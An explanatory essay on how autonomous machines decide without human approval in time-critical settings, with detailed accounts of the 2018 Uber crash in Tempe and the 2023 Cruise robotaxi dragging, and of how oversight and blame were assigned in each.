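# Robots that must decide alone: wrong choices in time-critical settings, and who oversees and answers for them

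## What it means for a machine to decide alone

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, air-defence batteries, planetary landers and implanted defibrillators (devices that shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm) are all autonomous in this sense, and all sometimes have to act before any person could review the choice. A car may have about a second before it hits someone, and a radio signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and a lander at Mars. If the machine chooses badly, people may die from an action that nobody approved, and engineers, regulators and courts have to settle how anyone could have overseen the choice and who answers for it.

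*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct external guidance. Most such robots run some version of a loop that the text calls see, think, act. Sensors collect raw data. Software identifies nearby objects, combines these observations over time to estimate where everything is, and selects a course of action. Motors or brakes carry it out, which changes what the sensors detect next. The parts run at different speeds, and on a typical small drone all of them run too fast for a person to approve each cycle. Object detection processes about 30 camera frames a second, the planner revises the path about 10 times a second, and the flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second.

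A machine decides alone when it selects and carries out an action with no human approval of that particular action. A car that brakes under the rule "brake for anything shaped like a person" decides alone in this sense, because the engineer who wrote the rule months earlier approved only a general kind of action. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly define autonomous systems as those that carry out critical functions without human input or oversight at the time. In a footnote, they object to saying that machines "decide" or "choose" anything, because machines execute processes. They may well be right about moral agency, and "deciding" should not suggest consciousness or a mind that could be guilty, but the choice of verb doesn't change the size of the oversight problem.

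In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from full human control to a machine that ignores people altogether. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7, it acts and then informs people. A machine at level 6 in effect decides alone if the time allowed is too short for a person to use the veto, such as two seconds for something that takes twenty seconds to understand. The American military's system-safety standard, set out in *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), also classifies software by whether there is time to intervene. Software is "autonomous" when there is no possibility of detecting the hazard and intervening before the mishap, and "semi-autonomous" when independent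 safety mechanisms have time to do so.

### When there is no time to ask

The decision window runs from the first moment a machine could know that it faces a choice to the last moment at which acting still changes the outcome. The review time is how long a competent person or group needs to understand the situation and approve, change or stop the action. A setting is time-critical when

review time > decision window.

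*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a preprint on software security, expresses the same idea as the ratio of the window to the time a competent person needs for review. When this ratio is below 1, nobody can approve each action. Designers can then either let the machine act within limits that people set in advance or leave the action unautomated.

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a person steps out 20 metres ahead. If nothing changes, the car will reach that person in about 1.4 seconds. The car can call on remote assistance, meaning people at a distance who answer a machine's questions or give it directions without driving it continuously. If a helper needs 5 seconds to look at the video and reply, the car would travel 69 metres in that time, so even a highly skilled helper could not take part in the decision.

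Even 1.4 seconds overstates the time available, because a car needs distance to stop once it brakes. The British government's standard figures for 30 mph (48 km/h), which appear in RAC's *Stopping distances*, allow 9 metres for thinking and 14 for braking. With the same braking force, a car at 50 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 5 metres, or a little under 0.4 seconds. After that, braking can only reduce the speed of the impact. A driver who reacts in 0.67 seconds, the time assumed in the official figures, would hit the person at roughly 27 km/h. Most drivers are slower. When Brake, a road-safety charity, asked the transport research body TRL for evidence, TRL put the average thinking time at 1.5 seconds, which means the average driver in this example would hit the person before braking at all.

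Choosing a lower speed beforehand can give a car more time to respond to a hazard. Under Rule 126 of The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should keep to a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. At 30 km/h, a car takes 2.4 seconds to cover the same 20 metres, braking takes between 5 and 6 metres, and the average driver stops with about 2 metres to spare. The remote helper would still respond too late. But people can set a driverless car's speed for a given kind of street in advance, with time to consult as many others as they like, and that choice largely determines how hard the car's later decision will be.

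A decision can be time-critical even when there are minutes to make it. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects automatic protection against any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, with no human action needed to make the plant safe. This is because operators have to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and complete it, and diagnosis in a power reactor may not be straightforward. Under the guide, plant owners make the same comparison as in faster settings, between the time available, which they get from engineering models of the fault, and the time required, which they get from task analysis, simulation or watching operators at work.

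Sometimes the review time has no upper limit, because there is nobody to ask. NASA requires that a crewed spacecraft be able to make itself safe if it loses contact with Earth or if its crew is incapacitated. This is a fallback action, which engineers build a machine to take when it is unsure or damaged, or has just had an accident. A car's usual fallback is to stop or pull over.

### What a group would add

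If there were time, what would be lost by leaving the group out? Mostly the chance that somebody else notices. Imagine two reviewers who each overlook one dangerous case in ten. If their oversights are unrelated, both will miss only one case in a hundred. If they overlook the same cases, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at one in ten. Ghanem puts this as a formula for a builder and a checker: the chance that a flaw gets past both equals the product of their average error rates plus a covariance, which grows as the two find the same cases hard. So the benefit of a group lies in its members' separate views, and adding heads without adding views buys very little. (Majority voting among several programs depends on the same thing.)

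When a group decides, its members can also disagree, and they tend to leave a record of their reasons because they have to persuade one another. Responsibility for a hard choice then falls on several people who had the chance to object.

Human review takes time, which is enough to rule it out in the car example. Ghanem argues that reviewers who see the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of it, and recommends that they record their own judgement first. The evidence for this is indirect and concerns people working with software, but it would be surprising if a committee whose senior member always speaks first did any better. People who approve a long stream of mostly correct actions also stop checking them. Sharing responsibility easily blurs it, because when six people sign a form, each can assume that one of the others read it. Ghanem proposes that a single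 named owner answer for the outcome at every level of automation.

### A lone machine and a lone human

People also make decisions without consulting others. Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. The alert may also be false.

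Inagaki modelled the expected loss from each choice and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over whether to abort a takeoff. The pilot should have it well below V1, the highest speed at which a takeoff can still be safely aborted. The computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, it depends on the situation. Displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" supports the pilot more directly, but in experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than switching authority between pilot and computer. The proof holds only under the model's assumptions, but it shows that putting a human in charge is not automatically safer, and that the lack of a committee cannot be the whole objection to letting a machine decide.

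Human and machine decisions differ partly because the same software may run in thousands of cars. Suppose that a driver and a driverless car both make a fatal mistake once in a million emergencies, and that each vehicle meets one emergency a day. Ten thousand vehicles of either kind would then average one such mistake every hundred days. The human mistakes would have varied causes, but a single situation that the software handles badly, such as a new type of trailer, could cause every car that meets it to fail, perhaps all in the same week. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or blind spot makes supposedly separate checks, programs or machines fail together. Shared software also allows one correction to reach all ten thousand cars, which doesn't happen when a single driver learns from a mistake.

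Another difference is that the driver who brakes late was there, whereas the people who shaped the car's response wrote code, chose training data and approved a release long before, without this pedestrian in mind. Nobody can blame the machine as they would a driver, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. The car also cannot explain itself as a driver can. Its logs may well be more accurate than a shaken driver's memory, but they may not show why it acted as it did. Wood and Rebera point out that with systems trained by machine learning on large datasets, even the developers may be unable to trace how a given input led to a given output.

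### Wrong actions and missed actions

A machine can fail by acting when it should not (a wrong action) or by not acting when it should (a missed action). For example, a car might brake hard for a drifting plastic bag and be hit from behind by a lorry, or it might misclassify a person as a plastic bag and fail to brake. With the same sensors and software, engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

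The trade has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *M* the cost of a missed one. Acting is the better bet when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, that is, when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If missing a person is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a person exceeds 1 in 100. Most of its braking near that threshold will be for nothing, which is how the design is meant to work. But somebody has to choose how much weight each error gets, and that is a judgement about whose injuries count for how much. The nuclear rules contain one such judgement. Under the principles ONR applies, operators must be able to start a safety system but must not be able to cancel one that has correctly started, because in a reactor a missed action is much worse than an unnecessary one.

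The stakes depend on how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how likely an error is and how many copies of the machine are in use. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, since it "converts an error into a cost". A firewall that blocks the wrong user, for example, can unblock them. Ghanem also concedes that physical systems, whose actions often cannot be undone, need separate treatment. These include cars, missiles and devices that shock the heart.

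### Before, during and after

Even when a machine decides alone, people can exercise judgement before the event, in designing and approving the machine; during it, if there is time to intervene; or afterwards, through investigation, recall and liability.

Reviewers have the most time before the event, but the least information. For actions too fast to approve one by one, Ghanem proposes an envelope, in which an accountable person fixes in advance which actions the machine may take and within what bounds, and others audit the results later. Wood and Rebera start earlier, with whether to deploy the system at all, and hold that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. Testing is supposed to inform both judgements, but it is not yet adequate for that. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe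 the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. In one of their case studies, a robot arm for catching space debris, some requirements looked satisfactory in simulation until the physical hardware showed its limits.

Most people take "human oversight" to mean review during the event, which a short decision window rules out. Wood and Rebera note that a person placed to intervene may still fail to do so effectively, because they may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too much. "Human operators are poor monitors," the aerospace professor Amy Pritchett warned, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*. She said that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help, so a supervisor must wait for trouble, then take over instantly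 in a situation they rarely practise. The supervisor remains responsible for a safe outcome throughout, which raises the question of whether the role exists to prevent accidents or to give someone responsibility for them.

Review after the event comes too late to help the victim, but it can protect other people. Any fault the investigators find is probably in every other copy of the machine, and a recall can take them all off the road. Wood and Rebera maintain that when a machine takes over a human role, responsibility may be redistributed but is never eliminated. Courts and regulators have to determine afterwards who is responsible, and they can do so only if the machine kept a usable record and its maker hands it over.

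## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a fatal error with one person watching

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she began to steer only a fiftieth of a second before the impact.

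The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent future ones, obtained the car's data for the whole trip. Most of the evidence about the machine's role in the crash comes from the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead. She was walking across the dry road from the left, and the street lamps were working. After the first radar reading, the system's classifications of her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they kept changing.

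| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
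| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path by combining its earlier positions with a goal typical of its class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The one remaining position gave no speed or direction, so the software's first prediction was usually that the object was standing still. If the classification lasted until the next reading, the software applied the typical goal and predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue up the lane beside the car. Neither prediction had Herzberg crossing the road, although her successive positions would have shown that she was.

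Recognising her as a pedestrian would have helped only partly. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could infer from their movement that they were crossing, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Its instructors used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for them, and operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely.

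At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg at that moment. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at about 0.85 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Uber had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, but the Tempe police calculated that the SUV could average 0.92 g on that road. Full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time. Even with a 0.2-second delay before the brakes took effect, the car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph instead of the actual 39 mph (63 km/h).

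### Action suppression

The car did not brake because Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for emergencies of this kind. The pause began when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or changing the braking more sharply than a set limit allowed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

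In Tempe, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but Vasquez may have taken the wheel before the slowdown started. The car had slowed by about 5 mph since it first detected Herzberg, mainly for a planned right turn.

Uber told investigators it had added the pause because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid something that wasn't there. The worry was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but a needless hard stop could cause the same kind of collision.

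The rules for braking after the pause are harder to defend. By then the software had spent a second checking the hazard, and Uber trusted that check enough to let the car brake firmly if it could still avoid a collision. If it could not, the car was to slow only gently, even though hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

The design relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but did not alert her when the pause began. The first sound came 0.2 seconds before impact, far less than the 1.5 seconds an average driver takes to react. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most people. To prevent the crash, Vasquez would have had to notice the danger before the software detected it.

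Uber later removed the pause in stages, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and made the software keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It reported no increase in needless hard braking, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

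### The brakes that Uber switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set up its cars so that these systems switched off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

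After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, varying her speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even when the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The pedestrian system was also specified for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when it detected her. However, Thatcham Research in Britain re-created the crash on a closed course at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's brakes would therefore probably have at least made the collision much less severe. They would have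 started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered the emergency, so the main difference was what each system did after it detected the danger.

Uber had also resolved the technical conflict by December 2018. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should have priority when both tried to brake. The two systems have run together since then.

### From two operators to one

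When Vasquez began training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. That autumn, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied that cost was a factor.

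Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that companies normally used a lone operator only with more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos on their phones said they would not have done it with a second person in the car. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to bring back the second operator.

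A lone operator spends hours watching a machine that rarely needs help. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and on the night of the crash it prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds. People in this position tend to stop monitoring closely, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Each improvement to the car therefore makes its supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain. Wired recounts that Google had the same problem in 2013, when employees testing its cars on their commutes typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google abandoned the trial within weeks.

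While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television talent show throughout the trip. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her last long glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

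Uber had an inward-facing camera in every car and could have discovered this earlier. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the others, so managers knew the problem kept recurring.

The NTSB concluded that the operator, had she been attentive, would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. This is, if anything, an underestimate, because the agency subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the SUV needs to stop, although at constant speed it would have covered the same distance in half that time. The police found that she could have stopped more than 42 feet (13 metres) short and called the crash "entirely avoidable". But these estimates apply to an attentive operator, and the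 research on complacency suggests that Uber could not count on having one after months of uneventful driving.

### The probable cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against their complacency, all of which the agency traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also said that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing had contributed to the crash.

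Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised how much worse people perform when supervising self-driving cars than when driving. The objection goes a little too far. Complacency may explain why an operator's attention drifts, but streaming a show was a choice, and Vasquez knew the rule against using a phone. The ranking of causes is still open to question, because Uber could foresee that some operator would stop watching, and it had removed the colleague and the automatic brakes that might have compensated for it. One could just as well call the lack of these safeguards the main cause and Vasquez's inattention the event that exposed it.

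The agency does not assign legal blame, so that was a matter for prosecutors. Federal law also bars the use of the agency's reports in civil suits for damages.

### Who faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously partnered with Uber, ABC15 reported, so neighbouring Yavapai County decided whether to charge the company. In March 2019 the Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to a letter quoted by KQED. The office did not explain its reasons, the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, but one may be that Uber had few specific rules to break. Arizona required no application to test self-driving cars and imposed no special safety requirements on cars with a person inside. Later British and European laws on makers' duties try to close gaps of this kind.

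In the same letter, County Attorney Sheila Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. According to Wired, she faced four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

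Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the first settlement let Uber avoid a possible court precedent on liability for autonomous cars. The company's part in the death was never weighed against Vasquez's at trial.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident involving an automated system, people misattribute responsibility to the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

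Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that started the accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

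The Tempe case fits this expectation well. Within about a day of the crash, the police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the operator. The police soon released video of Vasquez looking down, but the NTSB's first findings about the software came two months later. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged.

In other respects the case fits less well. Elish writes that the technology comes out looking faultless, but the NTSB published the software's failings in detail, and Uber then rewrote much of the software. Uber also stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Arizona operation. More importantly, Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have braked at any time, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were misled by the instruments they were watching.

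An obvious objection to Elish is that Vasquez neglected her most important duty. Flavio Beltran, one of the operators fired over a photograph, rejected any comparison with his own lapse, saying, "That's like going above and beyond not doing your job." Rachel Mitchell, the Maricopa County attorney, said that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets", according to Gizmodo.

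The reply is right that Vasquez broke a rule she knew, and blaming her for that is fair. But her guilt doesn't settle whether anyone else was also at fault. If she had put the phone away and simply been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped out, Herzberg might well have died anyway. The case against Vasquez would have been much weaker, but Uber's managers and engineers would have made all the same decisions. Elish's idea accurately describes how narrowly the criminal law concentrated the blame in Tempe, but it is less convincing as a claim that Vasquez didn't deserve the blame she got.

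### Do overseers feel responsible?

Elish is concerned with how other people assign blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how supervisors' own sense of responsibility changes when software narrows their options. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, the screen displayed six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

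The researchers divided participants into four groups. A simulated AI left the groups six, four, two or one of the actions to choose from. In the first nine scenarios, the action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups (*p* = .01 for each comparison). The ratings of those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The one-option group also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not vary significantly between groups. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI, although the results include a modest difference between the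 one-option and six-option groups.

Participants felt less responsible when they had less control, which was fairly accurate. A person who can only press one button or do nothing has little to decide, and participants rejected all the actions in under 2% of cases. But removing bad options did not noticeably weaken their sense of responsibility as long as some real choice remained. Faas and colleagues find this encouraging for designers, but warn them against "pseudo-choices" that leave a person formally in charge with no way to prevent harm.

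These were inexperienced volunteers and no real drone was at risk, so the findings may not carry over to professional operators. Vasquez's situation was also different. She had every control available to her but struggled to stay attentive for long periods without a useful warning, whereas the participants got a clear signal ten seconds before they had to choose. Even with that signal, the one-option group took an average of about 4 seconds to decide in the first scenario and 3 in the fifth, according to *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment. At 44 mph, a car covers 59 metres in 3 seconds.

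The one-option group was also the only one that chose significantly more accurately than the others, unsurprisingly, since its only button was always correct until the final scenario. In this experiment, the restriction improved safety only when it left the overseer nothing to decide. A company that keeps a person in such a role mainly to have someone answer for a crash is asking that person to accept responsibility for a choice the software has already made.

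## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a second error after the crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a woman on 5th Street in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first, knocking her into the robotaxi's lane, and fled. The robotaxi was empty and belonged to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, which had been charging for driverless rides in the city since June 2022.

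The robotaxi's software therefore made two choices that night: when to brake for a person landing in front of the car, and what to do once the car had stopped. It had less than a second to brake after she landed. Nothing outside the car limited the time for the second choice, but the software made it in a twentieth of a second.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Cruise also blacked out parts of Exponent's analysis as confidential.

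| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
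| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

### Braking late

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly. It responded in 0.53 seconds, faster than the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds Exponent allows for a driver who expects a hazard, but the car had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her. Braking a little sooner might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not estimate by how much.

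The decision window looks longer if it starts when the software could first have detected that she was in danger. The car had been tracking her for half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner considered only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. When the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

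At that point, based on the recorded speeds, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it would hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. Exponent's summary suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with these distances. Exponent argues more convincingly that most human drivers would also have hit her, since it allows them 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman objects that the analysis repeatedly switches its standard of comparison between a highly capable robot and an ordinary driver. The objection seems fair, because the industry often cites better sensors and faster reactions as reasons its cars will be safer than people.

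Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's approach to the crosswalk. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect the pedestrian. The second option leaves some room for argument, and Koopman calls the robotaxi's approach only a potential violation. But a slower approach would have given the software more time to react.

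After the Nissan hit her a few feet from the robotaxi, Cruise's software tracked her only intermittently. It last identified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and it braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead. Uber's software in Tempe had a different tracking problem, discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

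### Why the car moved again

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the car had separate software for detecting a collision and choosing a response. The car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

To locate the impact, the software used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before it happened. The lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane, because the rest of her was too close to the car. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Its programmed response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, rather than make the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

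The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its digital map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the location and moved the car to find another. If the software had correctly located either the woman or the edge of the lane, the car would probably have stayed still.

The car drove on after hitting something that its own rules treated as a possible person. In responding to a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, so a failure to recognise her as a person did not cause this movement. Koopman considers driving on after such a collision poor safety design, regardless of the error on the map.

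Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. That morning, the car had signaled a need for recalibration, and technicians checked one of its cameras, which passed. Koopman attributes the crash to functional insufficiencies, an engineering term for cases in which every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. Checking for broken parts would not reveal such a problem.

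A check for malfunctions ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned differently from the others. The software classified the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

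### Five hundredths of a second

The robotaxi stood still for 0.05 seconds. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona needed up to 5 seconds after the impact to connect, and then had to look at the video and work out what had happened. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel reviewed, one remote operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Cruise later told California officials that staff were connected while the car was moving but gave input only after it had stopped.

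Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could not have helped with the braking. But once the robotaxi had stopped, on a street with a 25 mph limit, it could have waited for one of them to look at the scene. Cruise's engineers had made the decision about what to do next time-critical by allowing the software to move the car immediately.

A remote operator might still have made the wrong choice. The video reached remote staff in Arizona slightly late, and they described the event as a "minor collision", after which Cruise's design allowed the car to pull over. The company took two hours to raise the crash to its most serious category. Remote helpers can also misread a scene or give a bad instruction, as Waymo found in 2025 and 2026. But an operator who had seen the woman hit the bonnet would have had good reason to keep the car still. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and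 told remote staff several times not to let the car move.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed the human supervisors from its cars too early, and that a supervisor could have prevented the dragging. Even a distracted supervisor would probably have noticed running someone over, though the Tempe crash suggests that one might not have braked in time. Exponent concludes that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

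### The minimal risk condition

Cruise described the pullover as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. California's regulations define this as "a low-risk operating condition" that a self-driving car adopts when its driving system fails or a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The intended result is usually a car stopped somewhere reasonably safe. Koopman points out that the engineering standard behind the term requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the word "minimal", that state need not be the least risky option available.

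Engineers choose fallback actions in advance because a damaged car may be unable to work out a better one. This works well if the main problem is inside the car. Cruise ranked malfunctions by how well the car could still drive. After a moderate malfunction, the car would pull over to a safe place, and if the main driving system failed completely, it would stop in its lane. But the ranking did not cover cases where someone was lying under the car.

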